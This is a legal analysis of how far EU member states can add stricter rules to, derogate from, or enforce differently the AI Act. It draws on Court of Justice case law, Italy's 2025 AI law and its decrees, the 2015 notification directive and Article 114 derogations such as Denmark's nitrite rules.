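# Can national carve-outs hollow out the EU's uniform rules for advanced AI?

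## What does the AI Act make uniform, and what does it leave to the states?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. It covers AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications or a camera network that recognises faces, and the large general-purpose models on which many of those systems run. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers vote, adopted the Act together in June 2024. They amended it in July 2026 through a further regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell AI systems or models into it.

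The legislators wanted one set of rules in place of 27, and they largely got it. But the Act leaves out national security, gives police and some other public bodies lighter duties, and relies on national authorities for much of its enforcement. Practice can therefore still differ between countries, for three reasons. Some differences are lawful exemptions, where the Act leaves a matter out or hands it to the states. Others are unlawful deviations, where a state passes or keeps a law that conflicts with the Act and can be taken to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as a result. A state may also have the right laws but enforce them weakly.

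### The market behind the law

The EU's internal market lets goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Differing national rules can block that movement even when no government intends it. In a hypothetical case, if Denmark limited talking dolls to 75 decibels and Poland allowed 80, a Polish factory making 80-decibel dolls would have to build a quieter model for Denmark or stay out of the Danish market.

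Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two main treaties, lets Parliament and Council replace differing national rules with common ones, provided that the purpose is to establish the internal market or make it work. The Council needs only a qualified majority of governments, rather than the unanimity required under Article 115, so a state can be bound by a rule it voted against. Article 114 also lets a state ask the Commission, the EU's executive, for permission to keep or introduce a national rule that diverges from the common one.

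The EU's power under Article 114 does not extend to taxes, the free movement of persons or the rights and interests of employees. An AI law based on it needs a market reason as well as a safety reason. The two can go together, since the article obliges the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes common rules on health, safety, the environment or consumers.

Nathalie Smuha (2025) names two motives for the AI Act in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal scholar's introduction printed with the text of the Act. Existing law did not sufficiently cover some of the harm that AI can do to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that states would start adopting their own AI rules to reassure their citizens. Certain states had already explored doing so, according to recital 3 (recitals are the numbered reasons at the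 head of an EU law).

A smaller part of the Act, some of its limits on law enforcement, rests instead on Article 16 of the same treaty, which concerns personal data. These limits cover remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by face or other bodily traits), biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by such traits), and risk assessments of individuals.

### Floors and ceilings

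The AI Act is a regulation, one of the two main forms of EU legislation. It applies directly, without each state having to write its own version, so firms and courts in every member state work from the same text. The other form, a directive, binds the states to a result and leaves each of them to write its own law to reach it, generally within two years, as the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex explains in *European Union directives*.

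How much room the states have depends on the degree of harmonisation. Under minimum harmonisation the EU rule is a floor, and states may be stricter. Under maximum harmonisation it is also a ceiling. Suppose the EU sets a common limit of 80 decibels for dolls. With minimum harmonisation Denmark could keep its limit of 75, as long as it respected the rest of EU law. With maximum harmonisation it could not, and a Polish doll that met the EU limit could be sold in Copenhagen unchanged. A state could not permit 85 in either case.

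Legislators often specify whether an EU law sets a floor or a ceiling for national rules. Workplace safety law is a standard example of a floor. *National legislation on safety and health at work*, a guide from the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, confirms that states may adopt stricter rules to protect workers and that national legislation varies as a result. Article 4 of a 2019 consumer directive, which the legal database Better Regulation reproduces as *Level of harmonisation*, sets a ceiling by forbidding diverging national provisions, including "more, or less, stringent" ones. Where legislators leave the point open, the Treaty is little help. *Models of Harmonisation* (2018), a book chapter on this question, calls it "evasive on the point".

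The AI Act has no article like the one in the consumer directive. The closest text is recital 1, where the legislators wrote that the Act prevents states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". This wording reads like maximum harmonisation, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves. Lawyers dispute how much national law the Act displaces.

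The AI Act explicitly allows states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out this provision, Article 2(11), in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act therefore sets only a minimum standard for protecting workers, which is consistent with the exclusion of employees' rights from Article 114 TFEU. A single regulation can combine full and minimum harmonisation.

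### What the common rules require

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. It regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys and lifts, with stricter duties for riskier systems.

Article 5 bans some practices. The European Commission's online overview of the Act lists nine: harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime, the scraping of face images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, biometric categorisation that deduces protected characteristics, live remote biometric identification by police in public places, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Several of these bans have exceptions, and those to the ban on live identification matter a good deal to police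 forces.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the Act's main safety duties. Two annexes define this class. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, the examination of visa applications and the evaluation of evidence by police. A provider may conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk, but it must then document that assessment and register the system. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

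Software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that sends the nearest lift car probably would not, because the 2026 amendment excluded convenience and efficiency functions from the definition unless their failure would endanger people. The Act itself applies only marginally to vehicles, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. The EU laws for those sectors are to incorporate equivalent requirements.

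Transparency duties depend on what a system does, whether or not it is high-risk. Chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, providers of generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form, and deployers must label deepfakes. The Act has no new rules for lower-risk systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, which the Commission estimates are the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU.

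The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Legislators added these rules to the Commission's 2021 draft after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A company that develops such a model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is so capable or so widely used that it may pose a "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's examples of such risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

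### Who owes the duties, and who enforces them

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting program to a supermarket chain that uses it to shortlist applicants, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A public body can be either.

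The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of the data, write the technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. It must also show that the system meets these requirements before the system goes on the market. Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, a public or private certifier that one state approves and whose certificates are valid throughout the EU. The deployer has lighter duties, which are to oversee and monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Public authorities, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

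*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a summary for the European Parliament, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" split between the states and the EU. Each state names one or more market surveillance authorities, which check the AI systems on its market, take complaints, and can restrict or withdraw a system. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and the states have no enforcement power there. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has also had sole charge of some AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles enforcement for the EU's own institutions.

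The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it can demand information from model providers and access to their models, require them to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have their models withdrawn. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

For the systems under national supervision, each state sets its own rules on penalties within the Act's limits, the highest of which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. National authorities can therefore enforce the same ban with different procedures, budgets and willingness to pursue contested cases. The Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would also depend on the states designating their authorities properly and giving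 them adequate resources.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the amended Article 111 as the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces it in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
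| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; deadline for states to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of all rules then in application, including the Commission's enforcement of the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; end of the grace period for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
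| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, give two reasons for the delay. One is that harmonised standards were late. These are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies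 missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

The other reason was that several of the national structures the Act needs, including the supervisory authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, were late. Slow administration in some member states thus helped to postpone the main safety duties for the whole EU, including the countries that were ready.

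Because of the postponement, no AI system is yet legally high-risk in December 2026. Article 6, which decides what counts as high-risk, does not apply until the high-risk chapter does, as officials pointed out in a working paper of the Council of the European Union. Authorities can currently enforce only the bans, the transparency duties, the modest duty on staff knowledge and the rules for general-purpose models.

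A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to its category is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

### What remains with the states

Some of the Act's exclusions are the same in every member state. The Act imposes no duties for purely private use or for systems that exist solely for scientific research, and no government can widen or narrow these exclusions. Most free and open-source systems are also excluded, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties.

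The Act leaves other matters to the states. Each government chooses, pays for and instructs its authorities, approves notified bodies and sets penalties. It may also decide whether to allow real-world testing of AI in products such as vehicles, under a framework that it must first notify to the Commission. National security remains a national competence, whichever body carries out the task. Some of these choices are ordinary administration, but others could let a state depart from the common rules. The table lists those, along with the routes through the Treaty and the courts.

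| Route | What the state would do | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules | Pass national AI rules that go beyond the Act | AI Act, recital 1 and Article 2(11) |
| Treaty derogation | Notify the Commission of a diverging national rule and seek its approval | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 114(4) to (6) |
| Challenge to EU powers | Argue before the Court of Justice that the EU lacked the power to adopt all or part of the Act | Treaty on European Union, Article 5 |
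| National security | Treat a system or task as a national-security matter outside the Act | AI Act, Article 2(3) |
| Public-sector exemptions | Rely on the exceptions and lighter duties for police and other public bodies | AI Act, including Articles 5 and 111(2) |
| Lax enforcement | Leave authorities without staff, money or the will to act | AI Act, Articles 70 and 99 |

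## Can a state add stricter AI rules of its own?

Whether a member state can pass a tougher law than the AI Act depends on pre-emption, which means that a state loses its power to legislate on a matter that EU law already covers. The EU and the member states share competence over the internal market, and under Article 2(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union the states may legislate there only to the extent that the EU has not. It is hard to tell how far the EU has legislated on AI, because the Act has detailed rules for some AI systems and none for most.

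### How the Court decides whether EU law fills a field

The Court of Justice set out its method in *Commission v France* (C-52/00), a 2002 judgment on the EU's product liability directive. The 1985 directive makes producers pay for damage their defective products cause, without proof of fault. France's law implementing the directive was more generous to victims. It covered losses below the directive's threshold of 500 ecus (the unit of account before the euro), made shops liable on the same terms as producers, and denied some defences to producers who had not acted to prevent the harm. France argued that the directive left room for better consumer protection.

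The Court disagreed. It held that the states' discretion depended entirely on the directive and had to be inferred from the directive's wording, purpose and structure. The wording, unlike that of some other consumer directives, did not authorise stricter national rules. The purpose was to give producers equal conditions of competition and let goods move freely, which differing liability rules would hinder. Structurally, the directive gave states a few specific options, but the Court held that harmonisation was still complete on the matters the directive regulated. France could keep liability rules that rested on another basis, such as fault or a seller's warranty against hidden defects.

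Scattered provisions of the AI Act also permit national law. Under the approach in *Commission v France*, permission for a state to set stricter rules about workers does not imply permission to set stricter rules about anything else.

The Court sometimes finds that an EU law regulates only part of a field. In *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016), tobacco companies challenged a directive that seemed to let states go further, for instance by requiring plain packaging. The Court upheld the directive by reading it as partial harmonisation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the judges relied heavily on explicit wording. The directive covered only "certain" aspects of labelling and packaging, referred repeatedly to aspects it did not regulate, and had a clause allowing states to go further in some areas.

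A state also may not re-enact a regulation's provisions as national law, because a regulation applies directly. This principle goes back to the *Variola* judgment of 1973, and it means a national AI rule can be unlawful even if it only repeats the Act. Agrati (2025) explains in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, an article on Italy's AI bill, that states may still adopt implementing measures. These must not obstruct the regulation's direct application or disguise its EU origin, and they must stay within whatever discretion the regulation gives.

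### How much of AI does the Act occupy?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, two scholars of technology law, noticed a mismatch between the duties and the scope of the Commission's April 2021 draft. The duties fell mainly on high-risk systems, but the opening article announced harmonised rules for the marketing and use of AI systems in general, which the draft defined very broadly. The draft would therefore harmonise the whole field of AI. This was unusual, because EU product safety laws do not typically harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements. States would lose the power to regulate a great deal of software on which the EU itself had placed no restrictions.

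They concluded that the draft fully harmonised the marketing of every AI system, so a state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI products, or make them accessible to disabled people, would need the Commission's approval under the Treaty. They were less sure about use. There was little precedent, because product safety laws had never before placed duties on users after installation, and the draft lacked the wording that had rescued the tobacco directive. Even if the Court decided that the Act harmonised only part of the field, companies could still challenge national restrictions on use as barriers to trade. They also warned of a "cliff edge" between systems with heavy rules and systems with practically none.

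*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, makes the same case more strongly about the Act as adopted. It argues that the Act's main effect is to displace national power over AI. In its view, the Act deregulates far more than it regulates, because it takes up almost the whole policy space while placing substantive duties on only a fraction of systems. The article objects that a debate focused on the detailed duties misses the law's purpose, which is to stop the market from fragmenting, but it does not attack harmonisation itself.

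A state could base a counterargument on Protocol 25 to the Treaties, under which EU action in an area of shared competence covers only the elements governed by the EU law in question, not the whole area. The state could say that the Act does not govern spam filters, since it sets no rules for them. Opponents could reply that legislators who sorted AI by risk and decided to leave the lowest tier free have governed that tier too. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, both positions are arguable, but recital 1, under which states may restrict AI only with the Act's explicit authorisation, favours the reply.

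Parliament and Council softened the draft before adopting it, mainly for rules on use. Recital 9 of the AI Act now accepts national laws whose effect is to limit the use of some AI systems, if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue other legitimate aims. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, where those laws are not specific to AI. Article 26(3) preserves other national duties on deployers of high-risk systems, as the draft already did. Article 50(6) preserves other national transparency duties on deployers, which probably settles one of the worries of 2021, that France might have to drop its rules requiring public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms. None of these provisions helps a state that wants to add requirements for the product itself.

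Contrary to the pre-emption scholars, Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026), in *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, treats the AI Act as a minimum standard. She reads recitals 7 to 10 as permitting proportionate national measures in areas such as healthcare, employment and public administration. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because the examples in recital 9 are laws that are not about AI, and the permission for employment comes from a specific article. Her reading is more plausible for deployers' duties than for providers'.

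### May a public body simply refuse to use AI?

The most careful defence of national discretion, Gill-Pedro's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (2025), rests on that distinction between deployers and providers. Providers must cover risks to fundamental rights in their risk management (Article 9), and public bodies deploying certain high-risk systems must cover them in an assessment before use (Article 27). Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that national law may add to the deployer's duty but not to the provider's.

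His reason is that provider duties and deployers' assessments serve different purposes. Provider duties let a company build to one set of requirements and sell throughout the EU. If a national authority demanded more, that would count as a product requirement under free-movement law, and the company could challenge it in court. A deployer's assessment has no such function, because a public body doesn't have to use AI. If it can refuse to use a system, it can also ask more questions before agreeing to use one.

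He gives the example of a local authority considering an AI spam filter. The Act does not require an assessment of the filter, but the authority may worry that it will discard emails from people in a mental health crisis, and he sees nothing in the Act that would stop the authority from checking. He would also let a planning authority extend its assessment to effects on businesses, although Article 27 refers only to natural persons.

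Recital 1 is an obvious difficulty because it covers restrictions on "use" as well as on marketing. Gill-Pedro answers with *Keck and Mithouard* (1993), a case about two French supermarket managers prosecuted for reselling goods at a loss. The Court distinguished rules about the product, such as its composition or packaging, from rules about "selling arrangements", such as opening hours. A rule on selling arrangements is not a barrier to trade if it applies to all traders in the country and affects domestic and imported goods in the same way. He argues that a public body's refusal to use AI is like a rule on selling arrangements, and that a provider has no more right to complain about it than Swedish meat producers have when a university puts more vegetarian dishes on its menu.

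A national measure can pass the *Keck* test and still conflict with the AI Act, so Gill-Pedro's analogy is not enough to support his argument. *Keck* interprets Article 34 of the Treaty, the general ban on barriers to trade in goods. Where EU legislation has harmonised a matter exhaustively, the Court tests national measures against that legislation and not against the Treaty, as it held in *DaimlerChrysler* (C-324/99) in 2001. The Court has also treated restrictions on use separately, in cases about motorcycle trailers in Italy and jet-skis in Sweden, where it asked how far the restriction kept buyers away from the product. Gill-Pedro replies to these cases that a deployer's decision does not influence consumer behaviour because "it is consumer behaviour".

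That reply is probably his best argument, and it does not depend on *Keck*. Recital 1 is about restrictions that states impose, whereas a school that decides not to buy an essay-marking program is acting as a customer and restricts no one. The Act does not require anyone to use AI, and it would be odd if a law meant to make AI trustworthy prevented a public body from concluding that a system was untrustworthy.

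The argument is weaker when a higher authority makes the decision. One school that refuses an AI product is making a purchasing choice. If the education ministry instructs every state school to refuse it, the market for that product in that country largely disappears, and if parliament also forbids private schools to use it, the state is restricting use in the sense of recital 1. Gill-Pedro accepts part of this. He excludes from his argument decisions that favour domestic systems, complete bans on use, and coordination between public bodies that partitions the market. He also writes only about public deployers, but Article 27 binds some banks and insurers too. A national law ordering them to assess more than the Act requires would be much harder to defend as a customer's choice.

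### What the Act expressly permits

A state has a stronger case for stricter rules when the Act explicitly permits them. The broadest permission is Article 2(11), the clause on workers, which also lets states encourage or allow collective agreements that protect workers better. Recital 9 adds that the Act does not affect the right to strike or to negotiate and enforce collective agreements.

However, Article 2(11) covers only employers' use of AI, so a state could forbid employers to dismiss anyone based on a software score, but could not rely on the article to make the software company redesign its product. It is also unclear whether job applicants count as workers, which matters because shortlisting is one of the most common uses of AI in employment. Article 2(11) removes only the obstacle posed by the Act, and other EU law could still limit stricter national rules. Veale and Zuiderveen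 Borgesius note that in *Viking* and *Laval* the Court used the Treaty's free-movement rules against collective action by trade unions.

The other explicit permission for stricter national rules covers remote biometric identification. The exceptions to the ban on live police use have no effect until a state passes a law authorising them, and it may authorise all, some or none. Article 5(5) also allows more restrictive national laws on remote biometric identification, and Article 26(10) allows them for searches of recorded footage. The wording does not confine these permissions to the police, so a state could plausibly also restrict, say, supermarkets that scan customers' faces to spot known shoplifters.

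### The duty to notify a rule in advance

A state that wants a stricter rule usually has to send the draft to the Commission first. Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires this for technical regulations, meaning mandatory product requirements and rules aimed specifically at online services. The state must then wait three months before adopting the draft, while the Commission and the other states examine it. If one of them replies with a "detailed opinion", a formal warning that the draft may obstruct free movement, the wait lengthens to four months for rules on services and six for most others. The state must also report what it intends to do about the objection. Measures that only carry out a binding EU law are exempt.

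The directive does not say what happens if a state ignores it. The Court settled this in 1996 in *CIA Security* (C-194/94). A Belgian alarm company had sued two competitors for saying publicly that its burglar alarm lacked the approval that Belgian law required. Belgium had never notified the approval rules. The Court held that private parties could rely on that failure, and that national courts must refuse to apply the rules.

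Four years later, the Court went further in *Unilever Italia* (C-443/98). Italy had notified a law on labelling the origin of olive oil but passed it during the waiting period. Unilever delivered oil without the new labels, and the buyer, Central Food, refused to pay. The Court held that the judge hearing the claim for payment had to disregard the Italian law, even though the dispute was between two private companies.

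The sanction is this severe because the procedure exists to stop trade barriers before they arise, and states would have little reason to take part if they could enforce rules they had not notified. It also gives a company facing a national AI rule an easy defence. The company only has to show that the rule is a technical regulation and that the state skipped the procedure. It does not have to persuade the Commission to act or prove that the rule breaches the AI Act. But if a rule conflicts with the Act, notifying it and waiting before adopting it does not remove the conflict.

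### Italy's law of 2025

Italy is the best test so far. According to a briefing by the lower house, the Camera dei deputati, the Italian government tabled a general AI bill in the Senate on 20 May 2024. That was three and a half weeks before the EU legislators signed the AI Act. The government notified the bill to the Commission on 2 August, and the Commission answered on 4 November with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814.

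Burelli's *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025) describes the objections using the parliamentary record. One concerned Article 23 of the bill, which required audiovisual content that AI had generated or altered, even in part, to carry a visible "IA" mark at the beginning and end of the broadcast. It also required video platforms to give users a way to declare such content. Article 50 of the AI Act already requires providers to make AI output detectable and deployers to disclose deepfakes, but it does not specify those details. Burelli considered the Italian rule unlawful both where it added burdens beyond Article 50 and where it duplicated a regulation that applies directly. She and Agrati do not discuss Article 50(6), under which Italy might have defended some of the labels as additional transparency duties on deployers.

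The Commission also objected to Article 5, under which public bodies were to prefer AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in data centres on Italian territory. The preference was more a free movement problem than an AI Act one, because it favoured data centres in Italy over those in other member states.

Accounts differ on whether the Commission's opinion raised further objections. Burelli reports that the Commission did not formally contest the bill's rules for particular sectors, such as health and justice. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb writes in *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) that the Commission also warned against extra constraints on systems that are not high-risk, and against placing supervision with agencies that lack independence from the government. Bokszczanin-Gołaś also cites the opinion on independence. Parliament then relaxed several of the sector rules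 as well, which fits the wider account better.

Agrati traced the changes to the bill. The Senate deleted Article 23. In Article 5 it replaced "critical" data with "strategic" data and made it optional for public bodies to prefer Italian data centres. It also replaced the bill's own definition of an AI model, which was wider than the EU's, with a reference to the Act. Patients would keep the right to know that a doctor uses AI but lose the right to an explanation of its benefits and logic. (Cleary Gottlieb describes the duty to explain as part of the final law, which matches the original bill but not the text that both houses had approved by June 2025.) The original bill had limited judges to using AI for organising their work and for legal research. The revised text instead reserves every decision on law, facts and evidence to the judge.

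The most important change may be in the first article. The government's draft, *ddl intelligenza artificiale* (2024), required the law to be applied in conformity with EU law in general. The text the Senate sent to the lower house, the Camera dei Deputati's *Disegno di legge* (2025), mentions the AI Act by name in the same clause.

The result, Law 132/2025, entered into force on 10 October 2025. Cleary Gottlieb reports that under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. An Italian judge can therefore interpret a provision that seems to demand more as requiring no more than the Act does. This protects the law from challenge but makes the purpose of some parts unclear. Article 3(4), for example, forbids uses of AI that would harm democratic debate through illicit interference. Paolanti (2025), in *Italy's Constitutional Gamble*, welcomes the aim but asks who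 would decide when a system has caused such harm. Read together with Article 3(5), the ban may not add much to the Act.

Italian scholars have mostly been critical, for different reasons. Burelli thought the bill would be superfluous even without its unlawful parts. Bokszczanin-Gołaś regrets that Italy included a clause giving up its freedom to set higher standards; Poland's draft law has no such clause. Agrati worries that officials will apply the Italian text because it is closer to hand, and that only litigation will correct them where it departs from the Act. She also thought that the preference for Italian data centres was still discriminatory after being softened, and that Italy still risked infringement proceedings.

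At least one provision looks vulnerable. It requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI systems and to have the related data processed. The data requirement has a basis in EU data protection law, which lets states set the age of consent to online data processing between 13 and 16. The requirement for access to AI is harder to justify, because recital 9 of the AI Act protects national rules on minors only to the extent that they are not specific to AI.

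The law left much of the detail to government decrees, generally due within twelve months, and two important ones have followed. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, covers policing and liability. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the decree creates a crime of failing to adopt the safety or human-oversight measures prescribed for high-risk systems, punishable by one to five years in prison if the failure endangers life or safety. It also helps injured people sue by presuming that a breach caused the damage and giving them access to technical documents.

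The new crime punishes breaches of duties that the EU has already set, which is much safer than creating new duties. But those duties do not apply before December 2027, so the crime can have little effect until then. The presumption about causation faces a different obstacle, the EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853). The directive covers software and, like its predecessor as interpreted in *Commission v France*, excludes more protective national rules on the matters it regulates.

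Legislative Decree 179/2026 followed on 23 October. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) describes it as the institutional half of the reform, with rules on inspections, penalties and regulatory sandboxes, and some on labour and trade secrets. The decree confirms the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister's office, as the main market surveillance authority, despite the doubts about its independence. The data protection authority supervises AI in biometrics, emotion recognition and justice.

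### Four invented rules

Austria could not lawfully require companies selling recruitment software to pass a test in an Austrian laboratory before putting the product on the market, unless the Commission approved the rule under Article 114(4) to (10). Scholars who disagree about much else accept that states may not add to the duties of providers of high-risk systems. The worker-protection clause would not help Austria, because the test binds the seller and not the employer. A company could ask an Austrian court to disregard the rule, and any failure by Austria to notify the rule would be sufficient grounds for doing so. The same test for a low-risk product, such as a recipe chatbot, would also be unlawful if the Act fully harmonises the rules for AI. If it does not, Austria would still have to justify the barrier to trade that the test creates.

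A school authority in Finland may decide that its schools will not use AI to mark essays. It is choosing how to carry out its own work, and no provider has a right to its business. It should apply the decision equally to Finnish and foreign products, and it is safer if it gives reasons that relate to its pupils. A national statute forbidding all schools, including private ones, from using such software would be legally doubtful, for the same reasons that Gill-Pedro's argument is weaker at the national level.

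The Act also allows a Dutch law that lets works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, veto an employer's plan to monitor staff with AI. Article 2(11) covers such a law almost word for word, even though the law is specific to AI and stricter than the Act. Germany's Works Constitution Act already contains provisions on AI in the workplace. However, the veto must concern the employer's use of the system. If the law required software companies to get a works council's certificate before selling in the Netherlands, it would become a product requirement like the Austrian test.

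Whether a state may create its own deepfake offence is uncertain and depends on the drafting. Article 612-quater of Italy's criminal code sets a prison term of one to five years for spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or audio of a person without consent and thereby causing unjust harm. This is probably lawful, because its aim of punishing harm to the victim differs from that of the Act's labelling duties, and it often applies to private individuals, whom the Act mostly does not regulate. However, it is open to challenge because it applies only to AI, and recital 9 gives the most protection to laws that do not single AI out. States can clearly criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, because Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women requires them to. An offence of publishing any AI-generated video without a label would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because it would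 regulate the same conduct as Article 50 of the Act, as Italy's deleted Article 23 did.

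## Can a state opt out of the Act or ban a system it thinks dangerous?

A state that may not add its own AI rules to the Act can still seek more protection in two ways. Its government can use Article 114 of the Treaty to ask the Commission for permission to depart from the common rules, or its market surveillance authority can use the Act's safeguard procedure to act against a particular AI system.

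### Permission to diverge

Under Article 114(4) to (10) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a government that lost the vote on an EU rule can still ask to keep its own. How hard it is to get permission depends on whether the national rule is older than the EU one.

A state may keep an older rule on any of the grounds in Article 36 of the Treaty, which include public security and the protection of human life and health, or to protect the environment or the working environment. A new rule must meet much narrower conditions. It must rest on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, so public health and security are not sufficient grounds. It must also respond to a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU adopted its own rule.

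The EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance and now the General Court, explained the difference between existing and new national rules in *Land Oberoesterreich v Commission* (2005). EU legislators know the existing rules when they harmonise a field, but they cannot allow for rules that do not yet exist, so new ones are more likely to undermine harmonisation.

For AI, the cutoff date is 13 June 2024, when the legislators signed the Act. If Italy had sought a derogation for its AI law, the stricter conditions would have applied, even though the government drafted the bill before that date.

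The state sends the Commission its rule and its reasons, and the Commission has six months to approve or reject the rule. It checks the state's grounds and whether the rule discriminates arbitrarily, is a disguised restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If the six months pass without a decision, the rule counts as approved. The Commission may extend the period by up to six months if the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health.

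Approval by silence gives a state only a limited opportunity. The Commission's time limit does not start until it has the national provisions. Denmark wrote in August 2007 that it would not apply part of a directive on food additives, but the Commission counted from 24 November, the day after it received the Danish rules. The state may not apply its rule while it waits. It bears the burden of proof, and it has no right to comment again before the Commission decides, so it has to put its whole case into the notification.

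If the Commission approves a derogation, it must immediately examine whether to propose changing the EU rule for everyone. If the Commission or another member state thinks a state is misusing these powers, it can take the matter to the Court of Justice without the preliminary steps of an ordinary infringement case.

### Denmark's sausages, Upper Austria's fields and Germany's toys

In 1995 the EU adopted a directive on food additives against Denmark's vote. Denmark had stricter rules on two groups of preservatives: sulphites, which can provoke severe allergic reactions in people with asthma, and nitrites and nitrates, which prevent botulism in meat but can cause cancer. Denmark asked to keep these rules, but the Commission refused in 1999 because it considered them disproportionate.

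Denmark sued and won in part. According to *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003), the European Court of Justice's press release on the case (C-3/00), a state that wants to keep an existing rule may assess a health risk differently from the EU legislators. It needs neither new evidence nor a problem specific to its territory, because scientists can legitimately disagree about uncertain risks. It must still prove that its rule protects health better and goes no further than necessary. Denmark lost on sulphites, where a 1994 opinion from the EU's scientific committee supported the directive. The Court annulled the Commission's refusal on nitrites because the Commission had not taken enough account of a 1995 opinion in which the same committee questioned the directive's limits.

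The EU changed its nitrite limits in 2006, and Denmark applied again. The Danish limit was 60 milligrams of added nitrite per kilogram for many meat products, where the new directive allowed 100 or 150. The European Commission accepted the Danish rules in its *Commission Decision of 23 May 2008* (2008). Denmark had recorded only five cases of botulism since 1980, none from meat, so the lower limits seemed safe. Its meat imports were also growing despite them. The Commission reasoned that every derogation obstructs the internal market to some extent, so the Treaty must be read as excluding only disproportionate obstacles. But it approved the rules for just two years, after which Denmark would have to apply again with fresh data.

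In its 2008 decision, the Commission treated Denmark's 2005 order as an existing rule because it was older than the 2006 amendment, even though it came ten years after the original directive. By the same reasoning, a national AI rule in force before July 2026 might count as an existing rule, but only where it diverges from something the Digital Omnibus changed.

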